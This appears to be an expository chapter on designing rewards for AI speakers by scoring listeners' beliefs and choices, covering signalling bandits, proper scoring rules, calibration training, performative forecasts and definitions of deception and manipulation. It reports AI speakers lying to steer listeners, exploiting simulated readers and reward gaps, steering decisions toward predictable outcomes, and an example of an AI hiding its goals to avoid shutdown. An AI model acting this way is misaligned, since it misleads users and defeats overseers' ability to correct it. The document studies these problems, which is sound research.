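A designer might prefer to reward the speaker for the listener's gains, since accurate beliefs are only useful if they lead to good choices. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* compares this approach with rewarding accurate beliefs, using a game called a signalling bandit. The game has nine objects, each with a colour and a shape, and an object's value is the sum of the values of these two features. For example, green adds 2 points, blue subtracts 2, and a circle adds 1. The listener doesn't know these values and must pick one of three objects. The speaker knows them all but can send only one message giving a value for one feature, such as "green is worth 2". The message can be false, and the listener takes it literally.

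The simulations include three speakers, all of them cooperative:

- The belief speaker maximises the log probability that the listener gives to the true values.
- The action speaker picks out the best object and maximises the log probability that the listener chooses it.
- The combined speaker maximises the listener's expected points over all the objects the listener might choose.

In an ordinary reference game, where one object is valuable and the rest are worthless, the three speakers behave identically, so we can't tell from such games which aim a speaker has. They behave differently once every object has some value. The table averages over all 84 possible sets of three objects. In the last two rows, the speaker planned for a listener choosing among all nine objects instead of the three in view.

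| Speaker | Share of messages that are true | Listener's points in the current set | Listener's points across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action, planning for the current set | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined, planning for the current set | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Action, planning for all nine objects | 44% | – | 0.75 |
| Combined, planning for all nine objects | 53% | – | 0.95 |

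The speakers who planned for the current set lied about two thirds of the time and more than doubled the listener's points. They lied because the listener makes mistakes, picking each object with probability proportional to exp(3 × its expected value). If the best of three objects is the only circle, the true message "circles are worth 1" leads the listener to pick it about 91% of the time. The false message "circles are worth 2" raises this to over 99%.

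Such help can lead the listener to make worse choices later. Suppose the speaker steers the listener away from a red object by saying that red is worth −2, when it is worth 0. The listener then has to choose between a red square and a blue square. Knowing nothing about blue, it picks the blue one, which is worth 2 points less. The speaker's reward doesn't fall, because it covered only the earlier choice. The health assistant that exaggerates a risk for a patient's own good causes the same problem if the patient later has to weigh that risk against another.

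As with the mushroom expert, planning for more choices makes the combined speaker more truthful. If it always sends the best message, it tells the truth every time and the listener averages 1.28 points, compared with 0.54 when listening to the belief speaker. The action speaker improves less because its messages focus on the green circle, the best of the nine objects, and help little when no green circle is available.

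A careful listener can undo some of the distortion. In their mushroom simulations, Sumers and colleagues modelled a listener that infers from a message the values that would have led a speaker to send it. This listener learns more than a literal one, but does worse if it assumes the speaker planned further ahead than they did. Inferring the speaker's planning horizon along with the values reduces that risk.

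Language models face the same choice between truth and usefulness. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) tested them as speakers in a signalling bandit. Training on human feedback made them both more honest and more helpful. Asking them to reason step by step shifted them toward helpfulness and away from honesty.

### Scoring a belief when the speaker is unsure

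Unlike the broker and the bandit speakers, a chatbot often doesn't know the truth, so the reward should make it convey honestly how sure it is. A proper scoring rule does this by giving a probability forecast the highest expected score when the forecast equals the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. Two strictly proper rules are the logarithm of the probability given to the truth and the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

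If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the average Brier penalty is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can remove the first term by setting p equal to q. The second term is unavoidable uncertainty, which is largest when q is one half.

Some penalties that look reasonable encourage overconfidence. Suppose the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, and the event had a 70% chance. An honest forecast of 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 would receive only 0.3, so a model trained on this penalty would learn to sound certain.

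Even with a proper score, a single case provides little evidence of whether a speaker misleads. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, since about 30% of such events should not happen. A speaker who leaves the listener 70% sure of something false may therefore have done nothing wrong, and judging the speaker requires an average over many messages.

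### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, applied a proper scoring rule to the beliefs of people who read a model's text. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts from what it writes. In the strongest version of the definition, answers that readers give a 40% chance of being right are right 40% of the time. In their example, a doctor reads a clinical note written by a language model, estimates the probability of each diagnosis, and chooses a treatment. Tracking the patient through to recovery would be slow and difficult, so they score the doctor's estimates instead.

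They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, in two steps:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs in response to the same request. Another language model merged them into one paragraph with statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the summary would say so. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly.
2. The model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to forecast the answer to a related trivia question. The reward was the log probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

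Questioning people or a large model at every training step would be too expensive, so the simulated reader was a pair of smaller models. One listed the possible answers found in the paragraph, and the other assigned each a probability. Those probabilities did not have to add up to one, so the writer could have gained by making every answer look likely. To prevent this, Band and colleagues penalised totals other than one. They also penalised the writer for drifting far from its starting point, to limit how much it could exploit the simulated reader's errors.

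Readers of the calibrated model's text were at least about as accurate as readers of text from a version of the same model trained only to give correct answers, and their confidence matched their accuracy much more closely. This held for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, it also held for science and biomedical questions, and for biographies of 500 people, a task the model had not been trained on. The calibrated model's readers were about as well calibrated as readers of text from GPT-4, although GPT-4 had far more knowledge.

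A model that is right 60% of the time and expresses 60% confidence in everything is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't tell which of its claims to trust. Band and colleagues checked for this and found that the trained model's confidence varied widely and tracked its accuracy. The study has two more serious limits. The researchers told readers to ignore anything they already knew, which real readers won't do. Many of the model's statements were also percentages, which leave little room for misreading, unlike "fairly sure" or "probably".

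*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) also used a simulated listener, but looked at whether it accepted or rejected each answer. The researchers trained the speaker to prefer answers based on both whether they were correct and whether the listener accepted them. The trained models were better calibrated from the listener's point of view, more truthful on a separate test, and more likely to decline to answer.

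### What has followed since 2025

Much of the later work scores the confidence that a model states, without a listener. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, observed that ordinary reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers makes calibration worse. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the reason, which is that such a reward treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q with each answer and used the reward

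C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q = p, the reward averages p − p(1 − p), which is p². The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues prove that this works with any bounded proper scoring rule, and in their experiments it improved calibration.

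The logarithmic score shows why the condition matters, because it is unbounded. Under this score, an honest answer with 50% confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. The model could earn a higher reward of 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

Scoring stated confidence doesn't require a simulated reader, which a model might learn to exploit. But it rewards the message rather than the listener's resulting belief, so it doesn't check how the listener understands "70%". *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to attach a confidence score to each sentence of a longer text, so the model can change the sentence as well as the score. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) deals with vaguer wording. It calibrates the confidence in an answer, looks up hedging phrases that convey about that much confidence, and rewrites the answer with them.

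A proper score can also stop being proper inside a training algorithm. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a model to gather evidence and forecast events, identifies this problem in GRPO, a popular training method. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in their scores by the scores' standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the attempts' forecasts are close together. With the raw Brier score, training pushes the forecast up when the event happens and down when it doesn't. Each push gets weaker as the forecast nears the outcome (1 or 0), so the pushes balance at 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every push equally strong, and since seven in ten are upward, the forecast climbs toward 1.

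Other recent systems still reward the effect of a text on a reader. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) trains a model to summarise what a student knows and rewards it for how well a second model can predict the student's answers from the summary. *MaxIM* (2026), a method for training models to summarise, has a fixed reader answer multiple-choice questions using only the summary. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1/3, and "not enough information" 0. A random guess among four options scores 0 on average, so a summary that leaves the reader guessing gets no more reward on average than one that leads it to abstain.

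### Which truths to score

The belief speaker in the signalling bandit was always truthful but led the listener to the best of three objects only half the time. Every true message was equally informative about the world, so the speaker chose among them at random, including messages about features that none of the objects had. Information can make a listener's beliefs more accurate without helping them choose, as when a broker tells a buyer the names of all the previous owners.

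The designer could score only the beliefs that bear on the listener's decision, but would then have to decide which beliefs those are. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) shows how much this depends on the listener. In its example, Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she says that she was just in Rome. This is a good explanation if Bob assumes that Rome was sunny, but a poor one if he knows that it rained all week or already knew about the trip.

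The listener's decision can help select which beliefs to reward. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) discusses a "utility score", which rewards a forecaster by the amount the listener gains from acting on the forecast. If the listener always takes the action that looks best, this scoring rule is proper, but not strictly proper, because many beliefs can lead to the same action. Someone choosing a house will buy a sound one whether they are 51% or 99% sure it is sound, so the broker gets the same reward either way and has room to exaggerate in ways that look harmless.

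Boeken and colleagues remove the slack by adding a strictly proper score, small enough that it never makes a worse action worthwhile. In the house sale, the right decision is always worth 1 point more to the buyer than the wrong one, so an accuracy bonus of less than 1 point would work. This is harder to do for a chatbot, because its designer rarely knows what every user is deciding or what each option is worth to them.

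If the designer instead scores the listener's answers to a fixed list of questions, the speaker has no reason to be accurate about anything else. The Among Us crewmates, for example, invented evidence. Similarly, if a buyer is asked only about the roof, the broker can leave out the subsidence without lowering the score.

Speakers may also leave out information that affects the score only slightly. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model wrote summaries of users, and one version of the reward was the probability that a second model gave to the correct prediction about the user. This version was especially easy to exploit. The summaries focused on the few facts that determined the prediction, mostly the user's recent activities, and left out subtler information from other sources.

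Drawing questions from a wide pool that the speaker can't anticipate increases the penalty for neglect, as planning for all nine objects did for the combined speaker. Band and colleagues' results transferred to new subjects, which suggests that the scored questions need not cover everything. However, they used trivia questions as a stand-in for the questions people face in real decisions, and they name a more representative set as future work.

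### Questions with no agreed answer

Any accuracy reward needs a standard to compare the listener's belief with. Questions like "Is abortion wrong?" or "Was she a great prime minister?" have no answer that all sides would accept as the standard. Band and colleagues removed subjective claims from the biographies before checking the rest, so those claims could not affect the accuracy figure.

Leaving such claims unscored is reasonable in an evaluation, but in training it means that the accuracy reward doesn't constrain them. If the rest of the reward comes from sales or ratings, the speaker will slant its opinions to increase those. A designer could ask a panel to judge these claims, but then part of the accuracy reward would become a reward for the panel's approval.

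Some disputed questions contain factual ones, such as what a law did, what most economists think, or what each side's main arguments are. A designer can score the accuracy of listeners' beliefs about these facts, which people need to form an opinion, without scoring the opinion itself. Where people disagree now but events will settle the matter, the designer can score forecasts, although the reward may arrive years later.

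Another option is to reward the speaker when the listener learns what the speaker believes, whether or not those beliefs are true, which is the general aim behind the Rational Speech Act formula. This rewards honesty even where accuracy is undefined. But a sincere speaker can still be badly wrong, and the designer needs a way to measure the speaker's beliefs.

### True beliefs reached by bad arguments

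A scoring rule evaluates the listener's final belief, regardless of how the listener reached it. Suppose a house has failing foundations, but the broker falsely says that the roof is about to collapse. The buyer correctly concludes that the house is defective, and the broker receives the full score.

Proper scoring limits this kind of overselling when the speaker is unsure. A broker who is 80% sure that a house is defective scores −0.50 on average by leaving the buyer 80% sure. Frightening the buyer into 99% certainty lowers the average to −0.93, because the score is so low in the one case in five where the house is sound. But a broker who knows the answer gains from anything that makes the buyer more certain of it. After an honest report of "defective", the naive buyer assigns a probability of only 0.931 to a defect, so inventing a crack in the ceiling raises the broker's score slightly.

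One reply is to score more of the listener's beliefs. A buyer who wrongly blames the roof will give wrong answers when asked what is wrong with the house or whether a new roof would fix it. Harding and colleagues build on the idea that an explanation helps people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. If the designer thinks to ask such questions, a listener who holds a true belief for false reasons should do badly on them.

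Another approach is to test the argument on other listeners. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a model to predict which of two images people will prefer and explain why. Such models can write fluent explanations of wrong answers. The researchers gave each explanation, without the final answer, to a second, fixed model (the listener) and found that accuracy fell sharply when the two models disagreed. They then rewarded the first model for choosing correctly and for how far the listener's probability for the correct image exceeded one half. Accuracy improved, most clearly on unfamiliar data.

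*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) cuts a model's written reasoning short, has several listeners finish it, and rewards the model according to how they complete it. A variant adds a reward for correct answers.

These methods favour arguments that lead independent readers to the right answer. False evidence for a true conclusion, such as an invented crack in a ceiling, would pass that test too, since it would convince every reader who couldn't inspect the ceiling. No scoring rule can settle whether such means are acceptable, because that is a dispute about persuasion itself.

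### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some messages change the thing they describe. A forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to take another route, and a forecast of falling share prices can lead people to sell. Researchers call such forecasts performative. An accuracy reward for a performative forecast depends on what listeners do with it, so it is partly a reward for outcomes.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. If the forecast is p, the probability of a run becomes

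f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is honest, in their sense, if it equals the probability of the event once the forecast has been made. Here, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are honest. The table shows the Brier penalty for these and two other forecasts.

| Forecast of a run | Probability of a run after the forecast | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
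| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly inaccurate, and it nearly guarantees the disaster. Near-certain events are easier to predict, so the unavoidable part of the forecaster's penalty shrinks.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a different one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never both honest and best-scoring. The error is limited by how strongly forecasts affect events, but it need not be small. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

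With only two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired. Such rules are impractical because they reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error as small as desired.

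They suggest changing the training procedure instead. The program holds the probability of a bank run fixed while it improves the forecast, then observes the new probability and repeats. The forecaster therefore never gets credit for influencing events, and under suitable conditions the process settles on an honest forecast. In the bank example, if each step sets the forecast to the latest probability, a process that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. Both forecasts are honest, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

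### Forecasts for each possible decision

The forecaster can also say what will happen under each decision the listener might make. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if they expect many infections, and the measures then prevent the infections. Any single forecast, whether of many infections or few, would therefore be wrong, but a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it stays right however people respond. Boeken and colleagues show that this approach works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome.

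Rewarding accuracy still gives the forecaster a subtle incentive to steer the listener toward decisions whose results are easier to predict. Suppose treatment A works half the time and treatment B a quarter of the time, and a doctor picks whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses A and the forecaster receives an average Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A works only 20% of the time, the doctor chooses B and the penalty falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody receives treatment A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

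One proposed remedy is the utility score with a small bonus for accuracy, which rewards the forecaster when the patient recovers. Another subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable uncertainty from the penalty. Honest forecasts for A and B then both have an average penalty of 0, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the doctor's choice. The estimate needs at least two observed results for each treatment the doctor uses. This second remedy also doesn't penalize lying about A, so the forecaster has no incentive either to lie or to be honest.

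*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of forecasts that affect events, and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation in that model. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) has several forecasters compete to predict the results of each decision, with scores set so that one can gain only at another's expense. Steering the doctor toward the more predictable treatment would make every forecaster's task easier, so it gives none of them an advantage. In a small simulated environment, training on this objective made forecasts more accurate and decisions better, and could remove manipulative behaviour that forecasters had already learned.

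## What makes an influence on belief unjustified

A designer who wants to discourage methods like inventing the crack in the ceiling can subtract a penalty for influence from the reward. But honest advice also changes beliefs, so the designer needs a test for which influences to penalize.

Checking for false statements is not enough to identify unjustified influence. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, however the audience interprets it. Under this definition, sellers who exaggerate are lying, but if buyers expect the exaggeration and discount it, nobody ends up with a wrong belief. Paltering misleads people without any lie. Other tests are based on the listener's beliefs or choices, the speaker's intentions, the method of influence, or what the listener would accept.

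### Five things a broker might do

Suppose a house has subsidence, which means that the ground under it is sinking. As before, buying a defective house costs the buyer 1 point, and the buyer buys if their belief that the house is sound is at least 0.5. The broker might influence the buyer in any of these ways:

- Lie: the broker knows about the subsidence and says that the house is sound.
- Misleading truth: the broker says that a surveyor checked the foundations last month, which is true, but leaves out that the surveyor found subsidence.
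- Silence: the broker knows about the subsidence and doesn't mention it.
- Fear: the broker would rather sell the buyer a different house, and shows the buyer photographs of people killed in collapsed buildings. The buyer becomes convinced that this house is defective.
- Honest mistake: the broker trusts an old survey and says that the house is sound.

In the cases of the lie, the misleading truth and the mistake, the buyer starts out doubtful, with a belief of 0.4 that the house is sound, and the broker's words raise that belief to 0.857. In the cases of silence and fear, the buyer starts out hopeful, with a belief of 0.6, and will buy if nobody says anything.

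### Did the listener end up further from the truth?

A message fails the truth test if it moves the listener's belief away from the truth. One version of the test, used in the belief misalignment measure, compares the belief with what the listener thought before the conversation. The lie, the misleading truth and the mistake fail because they make the buyer more confident in a defective house. Silence passes because it leaves the buyer's belief at 0.6, and frightening the buyer passes because it brings the belief closer to the truth.

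Sobel instead compares the belief with what the listener would have thought after some other message the speaker could have sent. A message m is deceptive if there is another message n for which

belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out the truth)

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and the belief after n gives the truth some probability. In other words, m leaves the listener with a diluted version of the belief that n would have produced. After the lie, the doubtful buyer assigns a probability of 0.143 to a defect. An honest "defective" would have made it 0.931, so the equation holds with p at about 0.15.

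Silence also fails under this definition. The hopeful buyer assigns a probability of 0.4 to a defect, and the word "defective" would have raised it to 0.857. Sobel's speaker always knows the true state, so honest mistakes don't arise in the model. A designer who applies the definition where speakers can be mistaken has to choose whether to judge them against the facts or against the information they had. The mistaken broker fails only when judged against the facts.

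If a house can only be sound or defective, it is always clear which of two beliefs is closer to the truth. With more possibilities, it may not be. Suppose the house has subsidence, and two messages would leave the buyer with these beliefs:

| | Sound | Bad roof | Subsidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After message A | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| After message B | 30% | 35% | 35% |

A does better on the logarithmic score because it gives the truth a higher probability, but B has the lower squared error, at 0.635 compared with 0.72. Under Sobel's definition, neither message is deceptive compared with the other. A designer who wants an answer in every case therefore has to choose a measure of distance, and different measures will penalise different messages.

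### Did the listener choose worse?

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by the listener's regret:

regret = listener's expected reward without the conversation − listener's expected reward after it

The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative, and neutral if it is zero. (The paper's printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the text defines positive regret as deceptive.) The lie, the misleading truth and the mistake each have a regret of 1, because they lead the doubtful buyer to buy. Silence has a regret of 0. Fear has a regret of −1, because it stops the hopeful buyer from making a bad purchase.

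A stricter version compares the listener's choice with the one they would have made with full information. Silence then has a regret of 1, because a fully informed buyer would have declined. But under this standard, a speaker is also at fault for leaving out facts it didn't know or had no room to mention. Under Sobel's less demanding definition, a message is damaging only if another available message would have led to a better decision. The broker's silence is damaging because a single word would have prevented the purchase.

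The comparison with no conversation has a different weakness. A penalty based on it would do nothing to stop a speaker from lying to people who are already about to make a mistake. If the broker tells the hopeful buyer that the house is sound, the buyer's belief rises from 0.6 to 0.931, but regret is zero because the buyer was going to buy anyway.

Regret and accuracy can also conflict. The health assistant that exaggerates a risk for a patient's own good improves the patient's choice by making their belief less accurate. Abdulhai and colleagues let the listener's reward depend on choices, accurate beliefs, or a mixture of the two. They compared these versions with the judgments of 50 people, who each rated how deceptive ten exchanges were in each of three scenarios. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with people's ratings.

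| Scenario | Regret over choices | Regret over beliefs | Both combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's judgments of deception followed false beliefs more closely than bad choices. The combined measure did best, but the researchers chose its weights by regression, which favours it in the comparison. It still left much of the variation in people's ratings unexplained, especially for nutrition advice.

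### Did the speaker intend it?

A liar and an honestly mistaken broker can say the same words to the same buyer, with the same effect. To separate them, a test has to consider the speaker. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, do this with structural causal games, which are causal diagrams with several players. Their definitions refer only to behaviour, so they apply to software as well as people:

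- A player believes a statement if it acts as though it had seen that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that it was false.
- A player intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were going to happen anyway, the player would be willing to switch to the other policy.
- A speaker deceives a listener about a statement if the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener believes the statement and it is false, and the speaker doesn't believe it.

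A war game illustrates the definitions. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own type and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 points if the target doesn't attack. It also earns 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

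In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only a signaller that retreats. The table shows the payoffs when the target follows this policy.

| Signaller | Target's response | Signaller's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | Doesn't attack | 3 | 1 |
| Weak, defends | Doesn't attack | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | Attacks | 1 | 1 |

A weak signaller gets more reward by defending than by retreating. The target still gets the most reward by leaving defenders alone, because nine in ten of them are strong.

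When the signaller is weak, its defence meets all the conditions for deception. The target falsely believes the signaller is strong, since it acts as it would if it had seen a strong signaller and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The signaller intends to prevent the attack, because if the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would earn 3 points by retreating and 2 by defending, so it would switch to the honest policy. The signaller also defends whatever its type, so its behaviour doesn't depend on being strong, and by the behavioural definition it doesn't believe it is strong.

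The signaller therefore doesn't have to believe the opposite of what it conveys. This makes the definition useful for language models, because it can also cover the indifference to truth that Liang and colleagues found in shopping assistants trained on approval.

The broker's lie and misleading truth fail the intention test. Silence fails if the broker stays quiet to secure the sale, but not if the broker forgot. The mistaken broker passes because they believe the house is sound. The appeal to fear passes, however calculating the broker was, because the belief it produces is true.

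*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) discusses an objection to excusing mistakes, made by Owain Evans and others: a system required only to say what it believes has an incentive to believe whatever is convenient. It could also carelessly repeat falsehoods it should have recognised. For example, a broker who never orders a survey can sincerely call every house sound.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that honesty also applies to the plan behind a statement. In one of their examples, a detective takes a pill that makes him temporarily believe the earth is flat so that he can get past a lie detector at a flat-earth society. He is sincere when he speaks, but taking the pill was part of a plan to deceive. Checking only his beliefs while he is speaking would not reveal that plan.

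Another approach avoids beliefs and intentions, because attributing them to software is contentious. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) asks whether the listener would act differently if they could see the truth. In its example, an AI system may or may not share a human's goals. It helps the human either way, because the human would otherwise shut it down. The human never shuts it down, but would do so half the time if they could see its goals. The system has an incentive to deceive because it influences the human's decision only through what the human can infer about its goals, and the human would sometimes decide differently after seeing them. This definition covers omissions, deception as a side effect of pursuing another goal, and hiding information that the speaker doesn't have.

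### Was it persuasion or manipulation?

The photographs of collapsed buildings pass all of these tests, since the buyer reaches a true belief and makes a good choice. Someone who still objects to them probably dislikes the method. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, and with coercion, which forces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) lists tactics that people commonly call manipulative, such as exaggerating the advantages of an option, nagging, making someone feel guilty, and heightening someone's fear to change their mind. It then examines several attempts to say what these tactics have in common.

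Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection and many lies, but it often doesn't fit nagging and guilt trips, because the target usually notices them.

A related idea is that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them. It doesn't cover the broker's lie, because the buyer reasons correctly from a false report. If the idea is broadened to any influence that isn't rational, it covers too much, including dressing well for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

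On Robert Noggle's trickery account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a person's attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this account as the most influential but rejects it. The account has trouble covering peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which needn't involve any trick. Other philosophers therefore treat pressure short of coercion as a form of manipulation too, such as when a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug.

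On the trickery account, the lie and the misleading truth are manipulative because they are meant to produce a false belief. The photographs are manipulative if they make the buyer more afraid than the danger warrants, as they would if the subsidence were expensive to repair but unlikely to hurt anyone. If the house really might collapse, they are closer to a warning on a cigarette packet. A good result doesn't excuse the excessive fear. On Massimo Renzo's account, a manipulator can interfere with someone's response to reasons even by getting them to do the right thing, if they do it for the wrong reason.

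An honest mistake is not manipulation, at least on Claudia Mills's account, because a manipulator must know that the reasons they give are bad. Silence is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even accurate information might be manipulative because of how someone selected it, but someone who says nothing may not be influencing anyone.

### Would the listener reject it?

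Under the acceptance test, the judgment depends on how the listener would react if they understood the influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Strudler thinks it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour only because they are unaware of it. Robert Goodin's test is whether the influence is deceptive and goes against what the person would presumably want.

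These versions can give different answers. A smoker might ask a friend to hide the cigarettes and lie about where they are. The lie works only because the smoker doesn't know the hiding place, but the smoker wanted to be lied to. An influence can also keep working on people who understand it and object to it, as when someone stays frightened after learning that a photograph was meant to frighten them.

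The result also depends on how much the listener gets to understand. In the war game's equilibrium, the target's best choice is not to attack, even if it knows that weak signallers always defend. If the target also learned that this particular signaller was weak, it would attack.

The broker who publishes a reporting rule raises the same issue. The buyer knows the rule and still buys, so in one sense accepts the influence. But when the house is defective, the rule has moved the buyer's belief from 0.4 to 0.5, further from the truth. Sobel shows that a message can be deceptive in this way even when the listener understands the speaker's strategy and updates perfectly. Regret for that sale is also 1, although average regret over all the houses is zero.

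Some listeners can't work out how a speaker is deceiving them. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies agents in this position, whose opponents can predict their reasoning but who can't predict their opponents' reasoning. Such an agent can still notice that its opponent isn't behaving as expected and respond defensively, for example by quitting the game. A chatbot's designer can't rely on users doing the same, because a skilled speaker may do nothing that users find unexpected.

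Nejati-Mehr and colleagues turn a similar idea into a rule for speakers. A speaker shouldn't assert something if they have reason to think the listener would find the speaker's evidence too weak for what is at stake. Someone who has read a weather report can say it won't rain to a person deciding whether to take an umbrella, but should be more careful with someone planning a dangerous hike. The mistaken broker follows this rule if they have good reason to think the buyer would trust the old survey for a decision as large as buying a house. If the broker knows the survey is too old for that, calling the house sound without mentioning the survey's age is less than honest, even if the broker believes the house is sound.

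### Where the tests disagree

The table shows the results for all five kinds of influence. For the truth and regret tests, it compares the buyer's position with what it was before the conversation.

| | Truth | Regret | Intention | Manipulation | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Misleading truth | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Silence | Passes | Passes | Fails if meant to secure the sale | Disputed | Fails if the buyer expected to be told |
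| Fear | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails if the fear is excessive | Depends on the buyer |
| Honest mistake | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes if the evidence suits the stakes |

The disagreement over silence is partly about what the speaker owes the listener. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that an honest act gives the other person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. What cooperation requires depends on the speaker's role. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would hurt a client isn't being dishonest as a lawyer, and a therapist may keep personal opinions from a patient. A buyer would expect more openness from an adviser they hired than from the seller's agent.

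Chatbots don't have a settled role of this kind. People use the same system as a friend, a therapist, a research assistant and a legal adviser, sometimes in one conversation. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which standards of honesty apply. A designer who wants to penalise silence therefore has to decide what role the system plays and what users can expect it to volunteer.

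A speaker who makes an honest mistake can also do wrong by staying silent after discovering it. *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that relies on an outdated rule and tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days away, when it is 15. The assistant then learns the current rule. A duty not to say what one disbelieves never requires a correction, because the original statement was honest. The paper therefore adds a duty of persistent honesty, which forbids a speaker from letting a listener go on believing something the speaker told them but no longer believes. If only consequences mattered, the assistant would have to correct the client while the client could still meet the deadline, but not after it had passed. A regret penalty would have the same gap, since a late correction doesn't change what the client loses.

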